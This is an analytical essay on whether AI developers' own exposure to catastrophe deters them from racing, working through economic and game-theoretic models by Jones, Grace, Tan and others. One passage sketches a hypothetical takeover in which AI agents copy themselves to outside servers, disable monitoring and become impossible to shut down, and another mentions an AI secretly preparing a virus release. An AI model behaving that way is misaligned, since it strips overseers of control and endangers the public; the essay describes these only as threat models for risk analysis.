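# Which AI catastrophes would harm the people who build AI, and which would spare them

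## What it takes for a developer's own stake to act as a deterrent

According to the shared-fate argument, the people who build advanced artificial intelligence will avoid causing a catastrophe because they would suffer it too. Matthew Barnett made this point in June 2024, in a comment on Barnes's guide for donors, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The guide had compared AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers, which keep the profit while society bears the harm. Barnett replied that developers also bear the risk of human extinction, so it is unclear whether rational and fully informed developers would have any reason to race.

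Some AI catastrophes might not harm the people who build AI. An AI system that killed everyone would kill its developers too, but one that put half the world's office workers out of a job might make its developers richer.

"Developer" here means the founders, executives and senior staff who decide how a frontier AI company (one of the few at the leading edge, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) builds and releases its systems. Their stake differs from the company's, because they can stay rich if it goes bankrupt and they are vulnerable to physical harm, such as infection by a virus.

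### Seven kinds of catastrophe

Most existing lists of AI catastrophes sort them by cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several of them, and a typical one is divided into malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI. One list in the survey sorts by accountability, which is closer to the developer's position but still concerns who is to blame, whereas the seven types below differ in who gets hurt.

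They also need a common threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilizational-scale damage to things without a price, such as democratic norms. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. By this standard a catastrophe need not kill anybody, so an argument based on developers' survival does not cover every catastrophe.

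Human extinction would kill AI developers along with everyone else, though some people would die sooner than others. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the example of an AI system that mines coal very aggressively. The system serves the mining company well in the short term, but harms everybody, including the company's people, if it gains the resources and control to mine to a destructive degree. If the mining went far enough, the planet would no longer support people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

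In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over people, whether or not people survive. "Loss of control" is a wider term for any situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people release such systems on purpose. In a hypothetical takeover, a company lets AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) run its data centers. The agents copy themselves to outside servers, switch off the monitoring and earn their own money. A year later, nobody can shut them down without also shutting down the banks and power stations that rely on them. The company's staff lose control before anyone else does, but whether they die depends on the agents' goals, so takeover needs to be considered separately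 from extinction.

An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen designed or altered to do harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reproduces a scenario in which an AI system secretly prepares an attack, then releases a lethal, highly contagious virus. The attacker could also be a person, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. People near the release, and the nurses and doctors who treat them, would fall ill first. A vaccine takes months or years, and clinical trials and manufacturing may take longer than finding a candidate.

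An infrastructure cyberattack disables systems that a society runs on, such as electricity, water, payments or hospitals. Bengio and colleagues describe cyberattacks as a series of steps: attackers pick a target, find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits it, and keep their access until they have stolen or destroyed what they came for. AI can help at several of those steps. If a criminal gang used an AI system to find a flaw in the software behind a regional power grid and cut the power for two weeks in January, hospital patients and people with electric heating would be in danger within hours.

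Mass unemployment would follow if AI systems took over paid work faster than the economy created new work for people. Economists disagree about whether this will happen. In a bad version, most firms stop hiring junior accountants, programmers and support staff over about three years because AI does the work for less, then do the same with senior staff. Bengio and colleagues see early signs of falling demand for early-career workers.

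Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting dominance over everyone else by controlling powerful AI. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that this could happen because states and economies have always needed human labor and consent, which has let people strike, refuse orders or vote their rulers out, and these checks weaken as AI replaces people. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate. If AI systems do those jobs, there are no people in them who could refuse. Opposition politicians, journalists and judges would probably suffer first.

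Degraded information means that people can no longer find out what is true or agree on it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a kind of pollution, because AI-generated content costs very little to make, which increases the supply of misinformation and contaminates shared information. For example, thousands of fake recordings of the candidates could circulate in the week before an election, and voters could stop believing the genuine ones too. The voters and the candidates would be harmed first.

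Mass unemployment, concentration of power and degraded information build up over years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies all three as "accumulative" risks. Unlike a pandemic or a blackout, they have no date that anyone could name. A developer could make a fortune and retire before the worst of the harm.

### What a developer can lose

A developer's most basic stake in a catastrophe is life and health, the survival stake. Developers could also lose money, since much of a founder's wealth may be in company shares, and they could face legal liability, including lawsuits, fines and possibly prison. Their reputation is also at stake, as is their political freedom, which they could lose like any other citizen if someone else gained control of the state.

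A power cut that kills thousands in another country could ruin a developer's reputation without physically harming the developer. Saeri and colleagues list liability, reputational harm and regulatory action as the reasons AI developers are vulnerable to AI risks, and contrast these with the direct harms to users and the public. Many of the losses they list are company exposure, meaning that they reach the developer through the company, by way of customers, courts, regulators, insurers or damage to the company's own data centers. These losses can be large, and whether liability gives developers enough reason to take care is a separate question.

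The shared-fate argument, though, rests mainly on the survival stake. Neither money nor legal skill can help a dead person, so the question here is chiefly about life and health.

A developer who holds back to protect strangers acts from conscience rather than self-interest, and the shared-fate argument is supposed to work even on developers who have no conscience. Children and spouses are a borderline case, since most people would count the death of their own child as a personal loss, perhaps the worst one. Including family makes the loss from extinction bigger, but the developer still has to weigh it in the same way.

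### Four conditions

For a survival stake to deter a developer from a dangerous step, four things have to be true:

1. The harm would reach the developer.
2. The developer believes that it is likely enough to matter.
3. The developer expects to lose more from the harm than to gain by going ahead.
4. Holding back would lower the developer's own risk.

Personal exposure is how much of the harm from a decision would fall on the person who makes it. Pilots are highly exposed because a crash would harm them along with their passengers. A factory owner who lives upwind of the chimney avoids the smoke at home but might still breathe it at an office downwind, so exposure comes in degrees.

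Personal exposure to a danger deters people only if they know about it. A carpenter who sawed asbestos boards all day in the 1950s was heavily exposed but had no reason to stop, because nobody had told him what the dust did to lungs. Deterrence therefore depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger, whether or not it is accurate. People in the field use "P(doom)" for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Barnett's version of the shared-fate argument covers only developers who are "fully rational and informed", which is a major limitation. He thinks the main danger from AI is that its effects are hard to predict, so developers may act unwisely out of ignorance.

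People who know a risk may still find it worth taking. Crab-boat crews know that the work can kill them, and they sign on for the pay. AI Impacts describes a person who must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet and trying to call the project off, and who sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. The person cares a lot about the future of humanity, but not ten times as much as about a career, which calling off the project would badly damage. At 1%, the future would have to matter about a hundred times as much as the damage to the career to justify calling it off. The same calculation applies when the developer's own life is at stake. A risk that lies decades ahead is also a weaker deterrent, because it leaves plenty of time to enjoy the proceeds.

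The easiest condition to miss is that holding back must reduce the developer's own exposure to harm. Suppose every home in a city burns coal. A family that gives up its stove still breathes nearly the same air, because the smoke comes from everyone else. Its exposure is high, but its avoidable exposure, the part it would escape by holding back, is close to zero. Only avoidable exposure can deter, so the family may be terrified of the smoke and still have almost no selfish reason to stop burning coal.

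AI developers may be in the family's position. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online essay about why people work on technology they think could kill everyone, describes an OpenAI researcher who reasons that OpenAI would destroy the world even if they quit, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down, so they might as well take the salary. The essay also warns that explanations like this one often oversimplify human psychology. An economist's essay, *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, applies the same reasoning to any worker who thinks of quitting. The company would hire a replacement, so quitting changes only as much as the two workers differ in skill. A commenter objected that a chief executive has far more control over what the company does, which seems right, so avoidable exposure grows with authority. A junior engineer has almost none, while the head of a leading company may have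 quite a lot, depending on how close the rivals are.

### A 2% risk of death, with and without a rival

A numerical example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a developer believes that releasing a certain system would bring a large fortune and a 2% chance of personal death. On a scale where the developer's current life scores 100 and death scores 0, the fortune adds some amount *g*, but only if the developer survives.

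If holding back removes the risk, the developer compares a certain 100 with 0.98 × (100 + *g*), where *g* is the value the fortune would add to their life. The two are equal when *g* is about 2.04. A fortune that would make life 1% better yields 98.98, so it isn't worth the risk, but one that would make life 10% better yields 107.8 and is easily worth it. So the same 2% risk might deter a founder who already has billions, for whom another billion changes little, but not an engineer with a mortgage.

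Now add a rival who will create the same risk if the developer doesn't. Holding back leaves the developer with 0.98 × 100, or 98. Going ahead still gives 0.98 × (100 + *g*), which is better for any gain at all, however small. The developer is in exactly as much danger as before, and the danger no longer deters. Between the two extremes the deterrent shrinks in step with the rival's likelihood of acting:

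| Chance that the rival creates the risk if the developer holds back | Developer's risk of death after holding back | Avoidable exposure | Gain above which going ahead pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 2 points | 2.04 |
| 50% | 1% | 1 point | 1.02 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2% | 0 points | 0 |

Personal exposure from going ahead is 2% in every row.

The table treats the danger as the same event, which happens only once, whoever sets it off. If each company's system instead carries its own separate 2% risk, going ahead after a rival has done so raises the developer's total risk from 2% to just under 4%. The break-even gain then returns to 2.04, so the rival makes no difference to the deterrent. The survival stake can also be a reason to build. A developer who thinks a careless rival's system would carry a 3% risk, against 2% for the developer's own, is safer going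 ahead even with no fortune on offer (98 against 97).

Economists study this situation as a preemption race, in which each side moves early for fear that its rival will move first. In one formal model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy, because both rivals bear it equally.

For any of the seven types of catastrophe, the developer's own survival is a reason to hold back only if the type meets all four conditions.

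## The view that developers' own survival restrains them

### Shared risk and honest mistakes

In a comment on Barnes's guide, Matthew Barnett argues that extinction is a bad example of an externality (a cost that falls on somebody other than the person who causes it), because "that risk is borne by both the developers and general society". He accepts that AI has externalities, but doesn't think this makes it unusual among technologies.

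Barnett thinks that externalities and ignorance of AI's effects, which he calls a "knowledge problem", call for different policies. A chemical firm that knowingly dumps poison because clean disposal costs more will dump less if the government taxes dumping. If the firm believes its waste is harmless, somebody first has to find out what the waste does. Similarly, Barnett would consider taxing AI development if its externalities were large, but if the problem is ignorance, he would rather investigate how AI is likely to affect the world.

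A longer argument on the same point took place under Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sharpe described the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches the smartest people at nearly everything) as "a powerful coordination problem". Even if all the competitors privately thought the race was reckless, each would fear falling behind if it slowed down alone.

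A commenter disagreed. The commenter granted that rival companies push each other to go faster, because one that is slightly ahead can make a fortune while the other goes bankrupt, but doubted that the actual pace of AI research was far from the pace that would be best for everyone. One reason was that other forces slow AI down. A politician who brings in export controls or regulation gets the credit, while the whole world shares the losses from the delay. The other reason, which was also Barnett's, was that the people who drive AI development receive a large share of both the risks and the benefits.

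Another participant replied that some AI leaders are driven more by a desire for power, and by fear of what rivals would do with it, than by money. The commenter accepted this about Elon Musk but thought him unusual. To the commenter, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft seemed more like conventional chief executives, who want profits and market share and would not benefit from either if they were dead.

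This version of the shared-fate argument implies that developers will accept roughly as much danger as the public would. That might be a lot, since people badly want the wealth and longer lives that AI may bring. According to the commenter, if developers go too fast, they have underestimated the risk or put a high value on the benefits.

The commenter suggested that if companies would prefer that everyone slowed down but feel forced to race, they should be lobbying for international limits while they race. The commenter knew of no such lobbying. This is weak evidence against that preference, because companies might also keep quiet if they expected any agreement to fail. The evidence would also no longer hold if their leaders began calling for limits.

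### What a selfish person would pay to stay alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much people should be willing to spend to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back so much on work, travel and shopping that the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so similar spending on AI safety could be worthwhile. Jones puts little weight on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up.

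The rest of his case relies on the monetary value of a life. When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value an average American's life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person (around $85,000).

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The extinction either happens once, at the end of a period of about ten years, or doesn't happen. The person is selfish and places no value on future generations. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

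*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on reducing it, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so *V* is 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess for *η* and 1% for *δ*. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so even with these cautious numbers a selfish person would spend almost 2% of their income on AI safety.

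For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that no amount of spending could remove more than half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk is 0.5% to begin with, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%.

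Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks anywhere between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. With his standard assumptions about everything else, a risk of 0.1% is too small to justify any spending.

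These results support the claim that people have strong selfish reasons to want less AI risk, but give less support to the claim that developers will act on those reasons. In the model, everyone pays and everyone benefits, whereas a single citizen who spent 15.8% of their income on AI safety would bear the full cost and barely change the risk. The head of a leading AI company could reduce it more, as long as rivals don't release something just as dangerous. Jones doesn't trust the companies to get this right. He writes that their actions have "huge externalities", and that a better arrangement could almost certainly help some people without hurting anyone.

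The $10 million figure is also too low to deter many developers. If a 1% risk of death costs $100,000, an engineer who stands to make $2 million from a release should go ahead. Sharpe offered a similar example in reply to the commenter. Two people share a button, and each push has a 10% chance of killing them both. Whoever pushes it gets $1 million if they survive. (Each push also makes the next one more dangerous, which gives both people a reason to push first.) For somebody whose life is worth $10 million, a 10% risk costs $1 million, while the expected prize is 90% of $1 million, or $900,000. A selfish person with average wealth should refuse to push the button, but would accept for a slightly larger prize. Developers would have to value their lives at far more than $10 million for survival to restrain them.

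### Why rich developers should be the most careful

Rich people probably value their lives at far more. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI system that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep the wealth they have gained.

Each extra year of use raises the survivors' consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because 1% of ten years' consumption is 10% of one year's. Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's yearly consumption. People should therefore start the system, get richer, and stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

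How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call log utility, the value of a year of life rises slowly relative to consumption. People should then run the system for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in that time.

If satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift it beyond, and the person's risk aversion coefficient is 2 (log utility corresponds to 1), the system should run for only four and a half years, for a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk falls to about 2%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't start the system in any of these cases, because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption and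 the cut-off falls from ten to five.

In Jones's formula, death scores 0 and an average American's life scores 6. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, no life can score more than 7. Even infinite wealth would raise the average American's score by only a sixth, so it wouldn't be worth more than a one-in-seven chance of death.

Jones points out that people on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. The same formula implies that the rich should be less willing. With the ceiling, somebody who consumes ten times the average already scores 6.9 and has only 0.1 left to gain. The table below applies Jones's formulas to four people who are each offered ten times their current consumption at some immediate risk of death.

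| Current yearly consumption | Highest risk worth taking, log utility | Highest risk worth taking, with a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40,000 (the average in Jones's paper) | 28% | 13% |
| $400,000 | 22% | 1.3% |
| $4 million | 18% | 0.13% |
| $40 million | 15% | 0.013% |

The richest person should be the most careful in both columns, but how careful differs greatly between them. If utility has a ceiling, a founder who lives on $4 million a year should refuse a 1% risk of death even for ten times as much to live on, whereas under log utility the founder should accept an 18% risk.

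It isn't clear which column describes AI developers better. People who start companies may be unusually willing to take risks, which would put them closer to the log column. They may also want things other than consumption, such as fame, power or the satisfaction of being first, and these may not lose their appeal at the same rate as extra mansions do. Many developers aren't founders. An engineer who lives on $400,000 a year has more to gain from a stock grant than a billionaire does, and less say over whether the company goes ahead.

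Jones finds one important exception, the possibility that AI will help people live longer. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, so a rich person may want them as much as a poor one. For example, a billionaire developer who has 40 years left and expects AI to add another 40 might accept up to a 50% risk of death, if all the years count equally.

Life extension, however, is a better reason to want AI than to want to build it first. As the commenter under Sharpe's essay noted, medical breakthroughs don't benefit only the company that wins the race. A developer could let a slower, safer rival build the AI and still benefit from the treatments, though a developer who is 75 might not live long enough to receive them.

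### When both sides would rather stop

Jones's calculations leave out rivals, which many people believe make caution pointless. They often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that nobody raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description is wrong if the danger is large enough.

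In the post, two sides, such as two companies or two countries, each choose whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or pause. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with AI that stays under control, and suppose that losing to such AI is as bad as winning is good, so the loser gets −*W*. Let *D* be the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and let *p*, or P(doom), be the probability that it does. If neither side builds, both get 0.

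A side that builds alone wins with probability 1 − *p* and suffers doom with probability *p*, so on average it gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. That is better than pausing only if

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The cut-off is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

If the rival builds, a side that pauses gets −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, since it either loses the race or dies. If that side builds too, its equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving −*pD*. The risk of doom is the same either way, so building is always better than falling behind.

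The next table gives one side's average payoff when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

| What the two sides do | Payoff if P(doom) is 5% | Payoff if P(doom) is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| This side pauses, the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At 5%, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Building beats pausing whatever the rival does, so both sides build and end up worse off than if both had paused. At 20%, a side whose rival pauses does best by pausing too, because building alone would lose it 1 point on average. But if the rival builds, building is still the better choice. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that the other will leave does better to leave too and catch a rabbit.

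The post uses this result to answer Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that deterrence can't work for AI unless P(doom) is "well north of 50%". In this model, the cut-off is 50% only if doom is as bad as winning is good. The post's author thinks it is conservative to assume that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, since doom means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

Near the cut-off, a pause requires almost perfect trust. With the same payoffs, a side that is unsure what its rival will do should pause only if it thinks the chance that the rival will pause is greater than (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*). When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 81% at a P(doom) of 12%, 44% at 20%, and 11% at 50%. The 10% cut-off is therefore the point at which a pause becomes possible between two sides that trust each other completely, and wary rivals would pause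 only at a much higher P(doom).

The cut-off also rises with *W*, which is larger when the people making the decision care more about winning. Most of us may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who are chasing fame and fortune might care a lot, according to an essay in TIME. The table above of acceptable risks for rich and poor people uses the same fraction, with *W* as the satisfaction a person would gain and *D* as the satisfaction they already have. A founder who lives on $4 million a year and wants only more consumption would therefore have a cut-off of 0.13% if satisfaction has a ceiling, and 18% under log utility.

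The post assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first can stop everyone else's system, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Its author notes in the comments that if a loser's system could also cause doom, pausing might be the best choice whatever the rival did, at least when P(doom) is high. That would support the view that survival restrains developers. But if losing the race isn't as bad as winning is good, both sides may prefer racing to pausing when P(doom) is very low. A commenter thought this plausible, because a rival who wins is unlikely to wipe the loser out and may share many of the loser's values.

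Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about countries. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous, partly because it could lead to war between great powers or to a loss of control over the AI. They call the situation a "trust dilemma" and think states would do better to cooperate. But their argument is about governments, and a government may fear for its survival when the developers it oversees don't fear for theirs.

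### What the view assumes

All of these arguments depend on what developers believe about the danger. In the Stag Hunt model with a 10% cut-off, a developer who thinks P(doom) is 2% will build even if the true figure is 30%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At that cut-off, a researcher who said 5% would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one who said 10% would be on the border.

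Barnett has some reason to hope that developers' beliefs about the risk will become more accurate. He expects the first general AI systems to be too weak to overpower humanity, so he rejects the idea that people have only one chance to get AI right. Developers would then have many attempts at making AI safe, and would learn from each how hard the problem is. This seems plausible for failures that show up early in weak systems. It is less comforting if some failures appear only in a system strong enough to do serious damage.

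Developers also have reasons not to look too closely at AI's dangers. After the exchange with the commenter, Sharpe conceded that "coordination problem" wasn't quite the right description, and suggested that the money and prestige of AI give people strong incentives "to not think too hard" about those dangers. The commenter replied that opponents of AI can be biased too, but accepted that the people who push hardest for faster AI are probably those who worry least about it. I think this concession weakens the view more than the commenter allowed, because fear of death restrains only people who are afraid, and they may be the least likely to end up running an AI company.

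A pause also needs "verification and assurance", which the post calls "the hard part". Sharpe expects checking compliance with limits on AI to be far harder than watching missile silos, because the same chips, algorithms and data serve both safe and dangerous systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* the post quotes, thinks any treaty would be extremely unstable, since each side would fear that the other was about to break out and gain a decisive lead. If he is right, two developers who are both terrified of extinction could still race.

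Finally, the harm has to reach the developer. Jones's typical person dies in the catastrophe, and in the Stag Hunt model *D* is a loss to the side that makes the choice. Suppose instead the catastrophe is mass unemployment and the developer is a founder with a large shareholding, who loses nothing when office workers lose their jobs. *D* is then zero and the cut-off, *W* / (*W* + *D*), becomes 100%, so a purely self-interested founder should go ahead however likely the catastrophe is.

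## The view that even the risk of extinction does not restrain them

Several writers think the shared-fate argument fails even for human extinction, where it should be strongest because AI developers would die too. A developer may consider the risk small compared with the career benefits, expect a rival to take the same risk anyway, hope that success will add centuries to their life, or not fully believe the danger is real.

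### A 1% risk against a career

In her article for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that people with quite normal values might still deploy an AI system that they knew could wipe out humanity. In her example, a developer sees a 1% chance that the largest model yet is the dangerous one, and would lose more by calling off the project than by taking the risk. If the developer values humanity's future at nine times a career, and calling off the project would cost half the career, then by those values the developer should deploy at any risk up to about 5.6%.

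Grace weighs humanity's future, whereas the shared-fate argument is about the developer's own life. Weighing the developer's life instead often leads to the same answer. By Jones's figures, an engineer who would lose $1 million in shares by refusing to work on the model should stop only when the risk of death reaches 10%.

Very rich founders are harder to predict, because more money may add little to their lives. Grace's argument therefore applies best to well-paid staff who are still building their careers, and they usually have little say over whether the model is released.

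Grace's developer also doesn't know at what scale models become dangerous, and so faces the same choice again with each larger model. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is 9.6% for ten models and 39.5% for fifty, but nobody ever has to decide whether to take a 40% risk all at once. Each step brings its own reward, so someone who takes all fifty isn't necessarily being foolish. By Jones's reasoning about wealth, though, a careful developer should become harder to tempt as the bonuses add up.

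Grace also considers people who, like the family with the coal stove, expect others to cause the harm anyway. She imagines a client who believes that AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from humanity. The client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and choosing the AI saves $9,900 while adding almost nothing to the danger. But only a handful of companies build the leading AI systems, so each company's choice matters far more than one client's.

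### When a rival would take the same risk

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two states that share the risk of ruin. Tan, a finance researcher, has since revised the paper and retitled it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He expects the main result to hold for any number of players, including private ones.

Whoever deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other player is the follower. Their payoffs are

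Leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of the prize, *π* is the probability that the AI is safe, *D* is each player's loss from global ruin, *I* is the leader's investment, and *S* is the follower's share of the prize. Tan expects *S* to be close to zero, because he thinks the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else.

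Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader invests 10 and wins 100 if the AI is safe, the follower wins nothing, and both lose 1,000 if it is not safe. The leader then expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. If nobody deployed, both would get 0, so racing makes both worse off. But each would rather lose 130 than 200, so each tries to deploy first.

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player subtracts one from the other. The difference is *πV* − *I*, or 70, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The next table repeats the calculation with a smaller and a larger catastrophe.

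| Cost of ruin to each player | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Smallest prize worth the risk without a rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 262.5 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 | 2,512.5 |

In all three rows, a player who fears a rival will deploy for any prize above 12.5, the point at which 80% of the prize covers the investment. When ruin costs 1,000, the same player without a rival would deploy only for a prize of at least 262.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows with the cost of ruin.

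Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as the other side also waits. He therefore sets the payoff from waiting at about 0. With the numbers above, waiting beats a first strike (0 against −130), and a more destructive war would widen the gap.

Tan also assumes that *π* rises the longer the players spend on safety research, so both would benefit from a delay. Suppose both plan to deploy when the chance of safety reaches 90%. Either could take the lead by deploying a day earlier, so the other plans to deploy two days earlier, and so on. Deploying first stops being an advantage only when *πV* equals *I*. With a prize of 100 and an investment of 10, that happens at a 10% chance of safety, where each player has an expected payoff of −900. It is hard to believe that two governments or companies would let the chance of safety fall that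 low, since people who can see where a contest is heading sometimes find a way to stop, but Tan's players have no way to agree on stopping.

The revised paper assumes ruin would be equally bad for both players and leaves unequal harm for future research. Unequal harm probably wouldn't change much. Each player compares its own loss from leading with its own loss from following, and ruin would add the same amount to both, whether or not the developer has a bunker. A loss that falls only on whoever deploys would change the comparison, which is why Tan considers making the leader financially liable.

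### Racing to save the world

So far both players have been equally careful. Tan then considers a player who expects its own AI to be safer than its rival's. If *a* is the chance that the player's own AI would be safe and *b* is the chance for the rival's, the advantage of leading (when the follower gets nothing) becomes

*L* − *F* = *aV* − *I* + *D*(*a* − *b*)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If *a* is 80% and *b* is 70%, the premium is 100 and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. The ruin cost no longer cancels out, and it now gives the player a reason to go faster. With a ruin cost of 10,000, the premium is 1,000, so the people most afraid of extinction may have the most reason to race.

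Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who justify racing by their confidence in their own approach. At most one of them can be right to think his company safer than the others, but the belief leads all of them to speed up.

Under the same formula, the risk of ruin can restrain a developer who thinks a rival's AI is safer than its own. Suppose the developer gives its own AI a 70% chance of being safe and the rival's an 80% chance. Leading then yields 70 − 300 − 10, or −240, and following yields −200, so the developer should let the rival go first. Founders rarely say that a competitor's AI is safer than their own.

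Some people hope that a smaller disaster, such as an AI system cutting the power to hospitals to balance the load on a grid, would act as a warning. Tan doubts it. The players might conclude that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but the greater harm would cancel out just as the smaller one did. For players who think themselves safer than their rivals, it would increase the saviour premium. A disaster might also lower their estimate of *π*, which doesn't cancel out. But in the example where both players are equally careful, that estimate would have to fall from 80% to below 10% before leading stopped being worthwhile.

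### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result for a market with many firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

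Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out of the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

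The effect of giving firms more money or computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Firms with more resources always reach AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also make doom less likely, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but in a crowded market extra resources make doom more likely.

In these models, developers race even though they share the danger, but that doesn't show how much the danger slows them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the incentive to race from the slowing effect of the shared danger. In Gan's model, three companies pass through a "takeoff" period, which lasts from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake.

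If the three companies race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all of them, at the speed that best serves their joint interests, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%. This pace is best for the companies alone, without counting any benefit to customers or the public, so even selfish companies would choose to go almost four times slower if they could choose together.

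A company that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger and risks losing the prize to a rival. Gan estimates how much each problem matters by removing them from the model one at a time. If the risk at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between the two levels of risk, even though each company still ignores two-thirds of the danger it could help to remove. If the risk at full speed is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap. The results depend on which problem Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the riskier case and 44% in the other.

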